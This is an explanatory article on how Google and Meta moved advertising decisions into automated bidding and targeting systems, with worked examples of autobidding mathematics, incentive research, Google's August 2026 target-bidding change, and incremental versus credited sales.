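# Delegating advertising to automated optimizers: what advertisers handed over, how they checked the results, and what it shows about ceding control

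## From choosing keywords to stating a goal

Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising space by automated auction. In the early 2010s, advertisers made most of the choices by hand: which searches to appear beside, how much to offer for a click, whom to reach, how the ad was worded, and which web page it opened. Both companies have since gradually moved those choices into their own machine-learning systems. In 2026, an advertiser can supply a budget, a goal such as more sales, and some pictures and text, and the software makes the remaining choices in a way that nobody outside the company can inspect.

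The advertiser is what economists call the principal, the party on whose behalf somebody else decides. The optimizer is the automated system that picks bids, audiences, placements and versions of the ad to score well on the advertiser's stated goal. The platform is the company that runs the optimizer and also sells the ad space, which gives it interests of its own.

### One shop in one auction

Suppose a small shop sells walking boots online for $100 a pair. In the older arrangement, the owner gives Google a list of keywords, such as "waterproof walking boots", and a bid for each one, which is the most the shop will pay for a click. When somebody types a search, Google collects the ads whose keywords match and runs an auction before the results page loads. An ad's rank depends on its bid and on Google's estimate of its quality, chiefly how likely people are to click it. A boot shop bidding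 $1 can therefore outrank a shoe chain bidding $1.50 if searchers are twice as likely to click the boot shop's ad. The shop pays only when someone clicks, and the price is usually below its bid, at roughly the amount needed to stay ahead of the next ad down.

The match type sets how closely a search must resemble the keyword. Exact match originally required the search to match the keyword word for word. Phrase match allowed other words around it. Broad match includes any search Google's systems treat as related, so the boot ad might appear to somebody asking what to wear in Scotland in November.

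A conversion is an action the advertiser has told the platform to count, here the purchase of a pair of boots. Attribution is the platform's rule for crediting that purchase to an ad. One simple rule gives all the credit to the last ad the customer clicked. Suppose the shop spends $1,000 on ads in a month and the platform credits them with 40 pairs. The credited revenue is $4,000, so the return on ad spend, or ROAS, is 4.

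Some of those 40 customers already knew the shop and would have bought anyway. Incremental sales are the ones that would not have happened without the ad. If there were only 15 of them, the ads caused $1,500 of revenue, and the incremental return on ad spend (iROAS) is 1.5. With $40 of profit in each pair before advertising costs, the shop is $600 ahead if all 40 sales are counted and $400 behind if only the incremental ones are. The owner can read the 4 off a dashboard but needs an experiment to find the 1.5.

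### What moved, and in what order

The first control advertisers began to lose was over the query, the words a person types. In 2014 Google stopped letting them limit exact match to the literal keyword, so plurals and misspellings also matched. In 2017 it made exact match ignore word order and small words such as "for", and in 2018 it added searches with the same meaning. The boot shop's exact match keyword could now enter its ad in an auction for "rainproof hiking boots", though the owner had changed nothing.

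Advertisers also handed over bidding during these years. Since 2007, Google had offered a tool that aimed for an average cost per conversion, and in 2016 it grouped its newer strategies under the name Smart Bidding. With autobidding, the general term for this approach, the advertiser states a target, such as a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 4, and the optimizer sets a new bid in every auction to meet it.

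Loose matching and automated bidding depend on each other. With one fixed bid per keyword, broad match is expensive, because the shop offers as much for the vague question about Scotland as for a search by someone ready to buy. An optimizer that predicts the chance of a purchase can bid only a few cents on the vague question. Google later offered a campaign setting that turned every keyword into broad match. According to PPC Land's *Google blocks new broad match settings before September 1 AI Max migration*, only campaigns with conversion-based Smart Bidding could use it, so advertisers who wanted Google to choose their queries this way also had to let it set their bids.

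With Performance Max, which Google launched in 2021, advertisers no longer buy ads by keyword. According to *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), they supply a budget, a conversion goal, creative assets (headlines, images, videos) and hints about likely customers. Google's systems then choose, auction by auction, where to compete, which headline to pair with which image, and what to bid. One campaign covers Search, Shopping, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and more. An advertiser can enter an audience, or up to 50 "search themes" for each group of assets, but Google's documentation describes the audience entries as indications, not restrictions on who sees the ad. If the advertiser uploads no video, the system makes one. Advertisers can have the system bid for the number of conversions or for their value, with an optional target for either, but they can't set bids by hand.

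Meta's version came a year later. People scrolling through Instagram mostly haven't searched for anything, so advertisers there had always targeted them by age, sex, location and interests. In March 2022 Meta grouped its automated features under the names Advantage and Advantage+, and in August it released Advantage+ shopping campaigns. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes an arrangement much like Google's, in which the advertiser provides an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets, and Meta's system selects who sees which version, where, and at what price. Under Advantage+ audience, most of what the advertiser enters about customers becomes a suggestion, and in practice only location and minimum age remain hard limits.

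Since May 2025, a Meta campaign has counted as Advantage+ only when its budget, audience and placement settings are all automatic. If the boot shop's owner excludes even one placement at campaign level, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status.

That same month Google announced AI Max, which brought much of the Performance Max approach into ordinary Search campaigns. It has three parts. Search term matching finds queries using broad match, the advertiser's existing ad material and the pages of its site. According to Google's help page, text customization uses generative AI to write new ad copy from existing ads and landing pages. Final URL expansion can send the customer to a different page of the site from the one the advertiser named. Advertisers who had stayed out of Performance Max to keep their keyword campaigns could now switch on many of the same functions inside those campaigns.

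Until 2026, most of the big steps had been optional, apart from the redefinition of exact match. That April, Google's *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) announced that campaigns using any of three older features would move to AI Max automatically from September. The three were the broad match setting, automatically created assets (an earlier tool for machine-written ad text), and Dynamic Search Ads, which build ads from a website's content without keywords. Advertisers objected to the timetable, and in June Google postponed the move for Dynamic Search Ads until February 2027 but kept the September date for the other two. *Google AI Max Migration Went Live September 1*, a post from the e-commerce agency Common Thread Collective, reports that the moves began on schedule.

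The defaults differed between the two groups. Campaigns with the broad match setting received search term matching, which was close to what they already had, and the text and landing-page features stayed off. Campaigns with automatically created assets kept machine-written text and also received search term matching. So if a shop had agreed to let Google write some headlines, Google now also chose more of its searches unless somebody intervened. PPC Land notes that Google had already blocked new campaigns of the old type on 3 August, and that the email it sent advertisers on 5 August did not mention this.

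Over the same period, Meta was retiring in stages the separate interfaces through which agencies' software created ads for shopping and app campaigns, in favour of the single structure with the three settings. Patel (2025), in *Upcoming ASC and AAC MAPI deprecation, Migration Options to Advantage+*, told developers that the new set-up would default to an "automation-first" configuration. Even renaming an eligible old campaign would bring up a prompt to upgrade. By 19 May 2026 no version of the interface could create the old types, and Meta had said it would pause the remaining old campaigns with the next major version, which arrived on 29 July. The campaigns Meta retired were themselves automated, so retiring them did not end manual advertising on Meta. An advertiser in the new structure could still turn a setting off, although by late August some were reporting that the placement control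 had gone.

| Decision | About 2012 | Google, late 2026 | Meta, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Advertiser, through keywords and match types | Google, in Performance Max and AI Max; keywords and search themes guide the system | Mostly does not arise: ads appear in feeds and videos |
| Bid | Advertiser, as a maximum per click | Google, in each auction, toward a goal or target | Meta, in each auction; the advertiser may set a cap or a minimum return |
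| Audience | Advertiser, by place and language, and on Facebook by age, sex and interests | Google, in Performance Max; the advertiser's audiences are hints | Meta; the advertiser's choices are suggestions, apart from location and minimum age |
| Placement | Advertiser, by choosing networks, sites or positions | Google, across all its surfaces, in Performance Max | Meta, across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and partner apps |
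| Ad text | Advertiser | Google combines the advertiser's pieces and can write new ones; the advertiser can switch the writing off | Advertiser supplies it; Meta picks versions and can alter them |
| Landing page | Advertiser | Google can substitute another page of the site where the feature is on | Advertiser, though Meta's AI has added extra links |

The table simplifies both the starting point and the end point. Some advertisers already used automated bidding in 2012, and Dynamic Search Ads, which chose the headline and the landing page, had existed since 2011. Google advertisers can still run a Search campaign with exact match keywords and AI Max off, and the September migration did not affect accounts that had never enabled the older features. When a search is identical to an exact match keyword, that keyword still takes first priority within the account.

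Even so, the direction is clear, and the platforms intend to go further. In June 2026 Meta announced tools for which advertisers need to provide only "the context and guidance", as summarized in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026).

### How much money runs this way

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta's end-to-end Advantage+ products had passed an annual run-rate of $75 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Meta's total ad revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year at the same rate, so a little under a third of its ad revenue came from campaigns of this kind.

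The growth behind that figure is harder to interpret. PPC Land compares the $75 billion with earlier run-rates of about $20 billion in late 2024 and $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but some unknown part of the tripling over those nine months comes from changes in what Meta counted. Meta gave the $20 billion for its shopping campaigns alone, while the $60 billion, according to Marketing Dive's *Meta AI bets supercharge marketing efficiency costs*, covered end-to-end AI ad tools "including" Advantage+. Between the two dates, Meta also began to infer Advantage+ status from a campaign's settings, so an advertiser who left the defaults alone could be counted as using it.

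Google gives no comparable figure for Performance Max or AI Max, but it does report its total ad revenue. This was about $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $63.4 billion from search, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*. Meta took in $63.06 billion in the same quarter. In April, Ervin put the number of advertisers on AI Max in the "hundreds of thousands". AI Max and Performance Max campaigns together generated about 70 million pieces of ad creative in the last quarter of 2025.

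*Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the number of advertisers using Meta's AI creative tools doubled from 4 million to 8 million in about four months and had reached nearly 10 million by October 2026. These totals include advertisers who use only one tool, so they show how many use the tools at all more than how much they rely on them. eMarketer's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI* reports that all six major US social media companies offer automated campaigns.

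### Why advertisers handed the decisions over

Part of the answer is the number and variety of searches. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and it has long said that about 15 percent of each day's searches are new to it. A person can set a bid for a keyword and revise it from time to time, but cannot set a different bid for each search according to the hour, the device and the exact wording. Nor can a list of keywords cover phrases that nobody has typed before. Software that handles both tasks even moderately well has an advantage that the boot shop's owner cannot match by working harder.

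The other common explanation is Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule. Apple introduced it with iOS 14.5 in April 2021, and it requires an app to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. Meta lost most of the device-level identifiers it had used to follow someone from an ad to a purchase. It could still estimate the missing link with a statistical model, but PPC Land points out that such a model needs more data than any one advertiser has. A shop that sells 40 pairs of boots a month cannot learn much from its own sales, but Meta can pool data from millions of shops.

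Signal loss explains Advantage+ fairly well but Google's history poorly. It sped up a hand-over that was already under way. Google loosened exact match and built Smart Bidding years before Apple's change, and it can tell what a person wants from a search query without tracking them across apps.

Then there are defaults, which I would be tempted to rank above both.

Meta's automated features are on by default, and eMarketer reports that some advertisers have had trouble turning them off. Meta also gives each account an "opportunity score", which grades it against Meta's own recommendations. In 2026 the online bookseller Bookshop.org found artwork in one of its Meta ads that none of its staff had made. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, traces it to an account update that had opted the business into a generative feature. Bookshop.org hardly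 chose to delegate its artwork. Yet the trade magazine Adweek reads Meta's terms from 30 October as making advertisers "solely responsible" for what the AI changes in their ads, even where Meta turned the feature on. Adoption figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, because they include both advertisers who tested automation and liked it and advertisers who never opened the settings page.

### A natural experiment that nobody randomized

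In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, so comparing the two can stand in for a trial. Advertising has had several events of roughly this sort. Google redefined exact match across all accounts, Apple changed its tracking rule in one software release, and in September 2026 Google altered the settings of campaigns whose owners had not requested the change that month.

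An imposed date is useful for research because advertisers who choose to automate differ from those who hold back. They may be growing faster, have more sales data, or be in trouble and willing to try anything. On its July 2026 call, Meta told investors about Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had set up each campaign by hand and saw a 13 percent incremental lift in purchases after it adopted Advantage+. Meta picked the example, and Underneat adopted automated audience, placement and budget settings together. Even if the 13 percent is accurate for Underneat, the boot shop cannot infer from it what to expect or which of the settings raised purchases.

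The September migration removes less of this problem than it seems to. It applied only to campaigns whose owners had already opted into one of the older automated features. PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto upgrade* reports that these advertisers could avoid the automatic change by turning the old feature off or by turning AI Max on early. The campaigns that Google moved therefore belonged disproportionately to advertisers who were content to wait or had not read the email about the change.

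Google also spread the migration over the whole month. A campaign untouched on 2 September might change on the 24th, so comparing August with September would mix old and new settings in unknown proportions. Google did publish a timestamp for each migrated campaign, so a better method would be to compare campaigns that had already moved with those still waiting. That would work if the order of migration were unrelated to how the campaigns were performing, but Google announced no rule to ensure this.

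Google designed the new settings to resemble the old ones, and for the broad match group they nearly matched them. If those campaigns performed about the same in October as in August, an advertiser would learn very little about the move from hand-picked keywords to a stated goal, because these campaigns had made most of that move years earlier.

Meanwhile, from 17 August, Google was changing how campaigns with tight budgets pursue their targets, so a shop with several campaigns could have faced two changes within a few weeks. Google's executives attributed the third quarter's slower ad growth partly to AI Mode, the company's conversational search page, which carries fewer ads, and partly to Asian advertisers who cut spending after the European Union ended a customs exemption. Either could change the price of a click. A boot shop also sells more boots in October than in August, regardless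 of how its bids are set.

Apple's change in 2021 has a more awkward defect, because it removed the identifiers that connected ads to purchases, which Meta also used to count purchases. Recorded conversions could therefore fall while actual sales held steady. Differences between Meta's figures from before and after April 2021 could reflect the change in how purchases were counted as well as any real change in sales.

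Advertisers also bid against each other, which distorts even an otherwise sound comparison. If half the boot shops in a country switch to automated bidding, the other half face different competing bids and pay different prices for their clicks, so their results no longer show what would have happened if nobody had switched.

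## How the optimizer turns a target into bids

A target is an average over weeks of sales, but the optimizer has to bid a dollar amount for a single ad before the page loads. Researchers at Google, Meta and the Chinese search company Baidu have published the mathematics that connects the two, though none of the companies has published the code it runs.

### From inputs to a bid

The advertiser enters a budget, the actions to count as conversions, a value for each, and usually a target for average cost per conversion or ROAS. When somebody searches, a predictive model estimates how likely that person is to buy after clicking. For the boot shop, a search for "waterproof hiking boots size 9" might have a 3 percent chance of leading to a $100 sale, so a click is worth $3 in expected revenue. For the question about what to wear in Scotland the chance might be half a percent, which makes a click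 worth 50 cents. The optimizer multiplies both figures by the same number. If that number is 0.3, it bids 90 cents for the first click and 15 cents for the second. (The predictions can be wrong, or right about something the shop doesn't care about. Assume for now that they are accurate.)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta in which the bidding agent produces one number per time step. The system multiplies that number by the expected conversion rate in each auction, and a campaign can enter thousands of auctions in one step.

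A feedback loop then adjusts the number from step to step. Their illustration is a proportional-integral controller, a standard device in engineering:

new bid level = old bid level + K₁ × current error + K₂ × sum of errors so far

Here the error is the share of the day's ad opportunities that have passed, minus the share of the budget the campaign has spent. K₁ and K₂ are constants that determine how sharply the bids respond. If half the opportunities have passed by noon and the campaign has spent 60 percent of its budget, the error is negative and the bids come down.

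Meta's production rule was different, but it was also a hand-built formula with adjustable constants. Korenkevych and colleagues used neural networks to find better constants from logged campaigns, then deployed the constants without the networks. They explain that even a slightly worse rule could cost the company millions of dollars within hours, and that advertisers strongly prefer agents with explainable behaviour.

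For a campaign with a target, the optimizer also has to compare the return so far with the return the advertiser asked for. According to a Google product manager cited in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026), bids scale in proportion when an advertiser changes the target of a steady campaign. Raising a ROAS target from 4 to 5 would therefore cut bids by about a fifth, and the loop would then correct them.

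### The problem the bids are meant to solve

Give each auction a predicted value v and a price p, and let x be 1 if the optimizer buys the ad and 0 if it doesn't. The budget is B, the target ROAS is T, and Σ means a sum over all the auctions in the period. The optimizer has to

- maximize Σxv, the total value,
- keep Σxp, the total cost, at or below B,
- keep Σxv at or above T × Σxp.

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, uses this as its standard formulation. The formulation leaves out profit and includes money only in the two limits, so spending less than they allow does not count as an improvement.

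Suppose for a moment that every price is known in advance. The usual method is to replace each limit with a penalty. Let β be the penalty for each dollar spent from the budget, and α the penalty for each dollar by which value falls short of the target. An ad is then worth buying if

v + α(v − Tp) − βp > 0,

which rearranges to p < kv, where k = (1 + α) / (β + αT). The two penalties apply to the campaign as a whole, so k is the same in every auction. The best set of purchases consists of every ad that costs less than k times its predicted value.

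In practice the optimizer doesn't have the prices, but in some auctions it doesn't need them. In a second-price auction the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins. An optimizer that bids kv on every ad wins exactly the ads that cost less than kv. The same holds for the wider class of truthful auctions, in which a bidder seeking only profit from a single item does best by bidding what the item is worth.

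If the budget is ample, β is zero and k equals (1/T) × (1 + 1/α), which is more than 1/T. With a target of 2.5, an ad expected to bring in $100 meets the target on its own if it costs $40 or less, but the optimizer bids more than $40. The average return can still meet the target because other ads cost less than 40% of what they bring in. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, describe the common multiplier as a threshold on marginal return, the return on the last and most expensive ad bought. In this section's notation, the threshold is 1/k.

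If the budget runs out first, α is zero, k is 1/β, and the target drops out of the formula. Google changed how it handles this case in August 2026.

A single multiple is generally not the best strategy in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Google's ad exchange moved to that format in 2019, and Li and Tang note that much of AdSense, which places ads on other companies' sites, followed in 2021, while Search and Shopping kept their existing formats. The optimizer also has to find α and β while the auctions are still running. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an algorithm for budgets that lowers the multiplier whenever an ad costs more than the average the campaign can afford, and raises it when an ad costs less. If values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, the algorithm's total shortfall against perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number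 of auctions, so the average loss per auction approaches zero.

Real markets are not that stable, partly because rivals run optimizers too. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, proved that two autobidders competing for two items can behave chaotically if each adjusts its multiplier in large enough steps. Tiny differences in the starting bids then grow until later bids can't be predicted. For smooth adjustment, they needed an elaborate market built so that the bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. Both results assume fixed targets, accurate values and no budgets. They show that chaos is possible, but how often it occurs in real auctions is an open question. Earlier work on similar dynamics guarantees advertisers as a group at least half of the best achievable value even when bids never settle, but it doesn't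 guarantee any one advertiser a good result.

### Meeting the target and losing money

Suppose a shop sells lamps for $100 and keeps $50 of each sale before advertising costs. It breaks even at a ROAS of 2, so the owner sets a target of 2.5 to leave some profit. The shop can buy three batches of clicks, which cost $20, $33 and $67, and each batch will produce one sale.

| Sale | Ad cost | Return on this sale | Average return so far | Profit on this sale | Total profit |
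|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | $30 | $30 |
| Second | $33 | 3.0 | 3.8 | $17 | $47 |
| Third | $67 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −$17 | $30 |

The optimizer buys all three, because $300 of revenue on $120 of ads is a return of exactly 2.5. The shop loses $17 on the third lamp, and its profit falls from $47 to $30, even though every prediction was correct and the dashboard would show the campaign on target.

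The first two sales beat the target, which let the optimizer buy a third that no lamp seller would knowingly pay for. With a stated target of 3, it would have stopped at two, since three sales can't average more than 2.5.

An owner who sees only averages won't notice the problem. To find the marginal return, the owner has to run two targets and compare them. Lowering the target from 3 to 2.5 adds $67 of cost and $100 of revenue, a return of 1.5 on the extra money, which is below break-even. In September 2026 Google was offering a beta experiment for comparing budgets and targets in Search campaigns (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Budget Or Bidding Targets For Search Campaigns Experiment*).

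With more sales available, the gap can be larger. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, work out the bid for a target cost per conversion when there are very many searches at different prices. The bid is never below the target and rises with it. If prices are spread evenly from zero upwards, their equation makes the bid exactly twice the target. Suppose the lamp shop could buy one sale at each whole-dollar price, $1, $2, $3 and so on:

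- A target ROAS of 4 allows an average cost of $25, so the optimizer buys everything up to about $50. The shop sells 50 lamps and makes about $1,250.
- A target of 2.5 allows an average of $40, so it buys up to about $80. The shop sells 80 lamps and makes about $800.
- A target of 2, the break-even figure, takes it up to about $100. The shop sells 100 lamps and makes nothing.

The most profitable target here is double the break-even return. That ratio depends on how the prices are spread, so it isn't a useful general rule, and advertisers seldom know the spread.

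*Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016), an auction theory paper, had already pointed out that a limit on average cost suits a return-on-investment goal, while profit calls for a limit on marginal cost. It also argued that advertisers rarely maximize immediate profit and instead have a mandate to hit a sales or revenue goal, often for long-term reasons. A lamp seller who expects the third customer to come back might accept losing $17 on that sale. But then the sale is worth more than $100 to the shop, so a value of $100 entered in the account is too low.

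Mehta and Perlroth give a more surprising defence of targets, for advertisers who do want profit. They worry that the auctioneer may change the rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the reserve price, the minimum at which it will sell. If the lamp shop openly bids its full $50 for every sale, the auctioneer can set the reserve at $50 and take the whole profit. If the shop instead states an average cost of $25, the auctioneer collects $25 per sale whatever the reserve is. Raising the reserve then makes the optimizer buy fewer sales, so the auctioneer earns less.

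That version has one bidder and one round. With several bidders, Mehta and Perlroth still find that a profit-seeking advertiser who distrusts the auctioneer prefers to set a target, under stronger assumptions about how freely the auctioneer can adjust reserves. They add that audits and repeated dealings could create the missing trust. If the auctioneer keeps to its rules, the two formats give equal results, provided the advertiser sets a target that makes the optimizer's highest bid equal to what a sale is worth, which the lamp shop's target of 2.5 does not do.

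### Whether to tell the optimizer the truth

Economists call a system incentive compatible if its users do best by reporting their wishes truthfully. The lamp shop gains from a stricter target because it wants profit and the optimizer maximizes sales. Most of the research is about a harder question, whether an advertiser could still gain by stating a different number when it does want as many sales as possible within its target, which is the goal the optimizer is designed for.

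An advertiser can gain by overstating its target if the system leaves room under the target unused. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), written partly at Baidu, gives an example with four advertisers willing to pay $4, $5, $2 and $1 per sale. All four compete for one ad, and only the $4 and $1 advertisers compete for another. If the platform enters each stated target as a bid, the $4 advertiser loses the first ad and wins the second for $1. Had it claimed $6, it would have won both, at $5 and $1, for an average of $3, which is still within its real limit.

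Li and colleagues then prove what a platform must do to remove such incentives, whatever the other advertisers do. The average cost it delivers must equal the stated target, and the advertiser's payoff must never fall as the target becomes looser. A platform can meet both conditions for advertisers who want revenue. For those who want profit, only a trivial system meets them unless the platform knows what each sale is worth to the advertiser. Profit per sale falls to zero as the cost approaches that value, and a platform that doesn't know the value can't make sure the cost stays below it.

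An advertiser can also benefit from how rivals react to its target. When it states a stricter target, its bids fall, which changes what other advertisers pay, and their optimizers respond across all their auctions. Li and Tang showed that after the market settles, the first advertiser can end up with more revenue than before. Their model assumes second-price auctions, fixed and accurate values, and one multiplier per advertiser.

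*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) showed more generally that advertisers can gain by misstating their targets or budgets in both first-price and second-price auctions when the optimizers bid as well as they can. First-price auctions remove that incentive if every optimizer has to use a single multiplier, but the rule gives advertisers other ways to cheat, such as splitting one campaign into several. The incentive to misreport can also disappear when there are two advertisers who rank the searches in much the same way, which suggests that heavy competition for every search favours honesty.

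Their worked example shows that an advertiser can gain by understating its budget. Two advertisers compete for four searches. The first values them at 2.1, 40, 30 and 20 and has a budget of 20. The second values them at 1, 20, 25 and 100 and has a budget of 49. In one stable outcome, the first advertiser wins two searches worth 42.1 and pays 19.11. If it claims a budget of only 10, there is a stable outcome in which it wins three searches worth 72.1 and pays 10. The rival's multiplier is much lower in that outcome, so each search the first advertiser wins costs less.

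But the three-search outcome is also stable at the true budget of 20, for instance with multipliers of 1 for the first advertiser and 0.3 for the second. Misreporting the budget therefore helps only if the advertiser would have ended up in the worse outcome by reporting it truthfully.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the earlier definition compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a lie, which is a severe test when several outcomes are possible. They instead compare the worst result of each for a cautious advertiser, and the best result of each for a hopeful one. On either basis, second-price auctions give an advertiser no reason to state a stricter target than its real one.

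This result is reassuring only within limits. Liaw and Zhu study targets but not budgets, and they don't consider looser targets, which might break the advertiser's real limit. For more than two advertisers, their proof lets optimizers place unrelated bids on different searches, including infinitely high bids that deter rivals at no cost to the winner. Real optimizers are unlikely to settle on such bids. When each optimizer uses a single multiplier, which is more realistic, the result covers only two advertisers.

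In other models, the agents learn by trial and error. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies two users who each tell a learning agent what an item is worth. The agents then bid against each other in repeated second-price auctions. A user can gain by exaggerating the value to their own agent, even though honest bidding is best in a single second-price auction. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) calls the contest between users a "meta-game", which they play by choosing what numbers to enter. The agents don't model one another's owners, so a user who does can exploit that.

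Work from 2026 leaves the question open. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) treats the multiplier as a strategic choice and finds that a stable outcome may not exist. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fully characterizes the auctions in which bidders do best by honestly reporting both their value and their required return. When these auctions don't use random allocation, the result depends essentially on the bidder's value divided by its required return, which is the most it can pay. But the bidders in this model want profit and compete once for a single item, so the model can't capture the source of the lamp shop's trouble, which is that cheap sales can subsidize expensive ones.

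For an ordinary advertiser, the lamp example matters more than the strategic results. The boot shop would need to know what its rivals value and which stable outcome the market will reach in order to exploit their reactions. It needs only its own margin and a comparison of two targets to avoid buying unprofitable sales, and that reason for stating a stricter target holds even when nobody else responds.

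### What Google changed in August 2026

Before 17 August 2026, many Google advertisers were getting better results than they had asked for, as Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* confirms. A campaign with a target of $10 per conversion might actually pay $5 if it was "Limited by budget", Google's label for a campaign that could spend more than its daily budget allows. From 17 August, the system would deliver "closer to a $10 actual CPA" (cost per acquisition), and advertisers who wanted to keep paying $5 had to enter $5 as their target. Google said it wouldn't change anyone's target or budget itself.

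The change covered Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Demand Gen (campaigns on YouTube, Gmail and similar surfaces) and Travel. Display and Hotel campaigns already worked the new way. Google finished the rollout on 27 August, according to its updated help page, quoted in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026).

The old behaviour is the textbook solution when the budget runs out first. The target stops affecting bids, and the optimizer lowers them enough for the budget to last, so it buys the cheapest conversions. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce, a company that manages Google ads for retailers, cites a Google slide that describes the same mechanism, according to *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026).

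Google made the change to make results more predictable. Its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* calls the old results confusing because costs shifted whenever an advertiser altered the budget. A small model reproduces both the shifting costs and the drawback of the fix. In it, two conversions are available at each whole-dollar price, and the target is $10. The new system bids as if the budget were ample, then enters only as many auctions as the budget allows. Google hasn't published its rule, so this model is a sketch fitted to the company's $10 and $5 example.

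| Daily budget | Conversions, old behaviour | Average cost | Conversions, new behaviour | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | $5 | 10 | $10 |
| $200 | 28 | $7 | 20 | $10 |
| $400 | 40 | $10 | 40 | $10 |

Under the old behaviour, an advertiser who saw an average cost of $5 per conversion and doubled the budget from $100 to $200 would get only 8 more conversions, at about $12 each, so the average was a poor guide to what more money would buy. Under the new behaviour, every $100 buys 10 conversions until the budget reaches $400, but an advertiser who can't raise the budget above $100 gets half as many conversions as before.

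Google said the change "will not directly result in increased spend". That is true for a campaign that already used its whole budget, but it leaves out that each conversion costs more.

Google had changed the target from a minimum level of performance to something closer to a value the system tries to match. This brings the system nearer to the condition that Li and colleagues derived, since delivered cost now matches stated cost. The other half of their condition fails if the budget is fixed, because a looser target then buys fewer conversions. In the sketch, an advertiser with $100 a day and a real limit of $10 does best by claiming a limit of $5. Google's Bid Target Adjustment Tool, which appeared in July, let advertisers make roughly that change by setting the target to recent performance. An advertiser who had entered $10 as a safety limit, never expecting to pay it, now had a reason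 to state a different limit.

Advertisers with a fixed budget could also switch to Maximize conversions, which spends the full budget without a target. That restores the search for cheap conversions but removes the upper limit on their average cost. As Google describes them, neither setting is designed to get the most conversions the budget will buy at an average cost of no more than $10, which is the problem researchers study.

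The effect seems to have been real and quick. Rijo reports that the median budget-limited campaign in Smarter Ecommerce's sample had been beating its ROAS target by about 20 percent and fell roughly to the target within three weeks. With spending unchanged, that fall would reduce recorded revenue by about a sixth. One British homeware retailer's cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. The data come from one company's clients, mostly retailers, and the typical loss was much smaller than the halving in Google's own example.

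*Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Ryan's chart of the median cost per click, which rose for budget-limited campaigns and diverged from the figure for unlimited ones. Ryan's explanation is that a pool of cheap clicks had become available to campaigns with money to spare. If so, the change gave unlimited campaigns some of the cheap clicks that limited ones lost, and the gap between the two lines overstates the limited campaigns' losses.

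Google advises advertisers to keep the daily budget comfortably above what the campaign normally spends. If an advertiser does this, the budget no longer limits the campaign, and the August change doesn't affect it. The target is then the only limit on spending, as it was for the lamp shop when the optimizer bought the third sale.

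## How counted results depart from real value

Every bid described so far is a multiple of v, the predicted value of a click, and v covers whatever the account counts. Some counted sales would have happened without the ad. Some counted leads come from bots or from people who will never buy. Counted revenue can include money that a shop has to pass on to others.

How evenly the error falls matters more than how large it is. If every counted value is double the true one, the optimizer still ranks the clicks in the right order, and the advertiser can correct for this by doubling the target ROAS. If the error is bigger for some customers than for others, the ranking is wrong, and no single target will fix it.

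### Sales that would have happened anyway

Let p₁ be the chance that a person buys if they see the ad, and p₀ the chance that the same person buys if they don't. The ad is then worth

(p₁ − p₀) × value of the sale.

Researchers call p₁ − p₀ the lift, where p₁ is the probability that a person buys after seeing an ad and p₀ is the probability that the same person buys without seeing it. The ad's real value is the lift times the value of the purchase, but a platform that credits the ad with every purchase that follows it counts p₁ times that value. The platform can't observe the lift directly, because the same person can't both see the ad and not see it.

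In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015), Xu, Shao and colleagues give an example with two people and an advertiser who pays $100 per credited purchase. The ad raises the first person's chance of buying from 3 to 4 percent and the second person's from 0.1 to 2 percent. An optimizer that bids according to the chance of buying with the ad offers $4 for the first person and $2 for the second, even though the ad has a larger effect on the second. If a rival bids $3.50 for each, the advertiser reaches only the first person and can expect 0.041 purchases from the pair. Reaching only the second would have produced an expected 0.05.

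The same thing happens to budgets. Suppose a shop runs two campaigns, one aimed mostly at people who have already put something in their basket and one at people who have never heard of the shop.

| | Campaign X | Campaign Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Revenue the platform credits to the ads | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| ROAS | 5 | 3 |
| Revenue the ads caused | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| iROAS | 1 | 2.4 |

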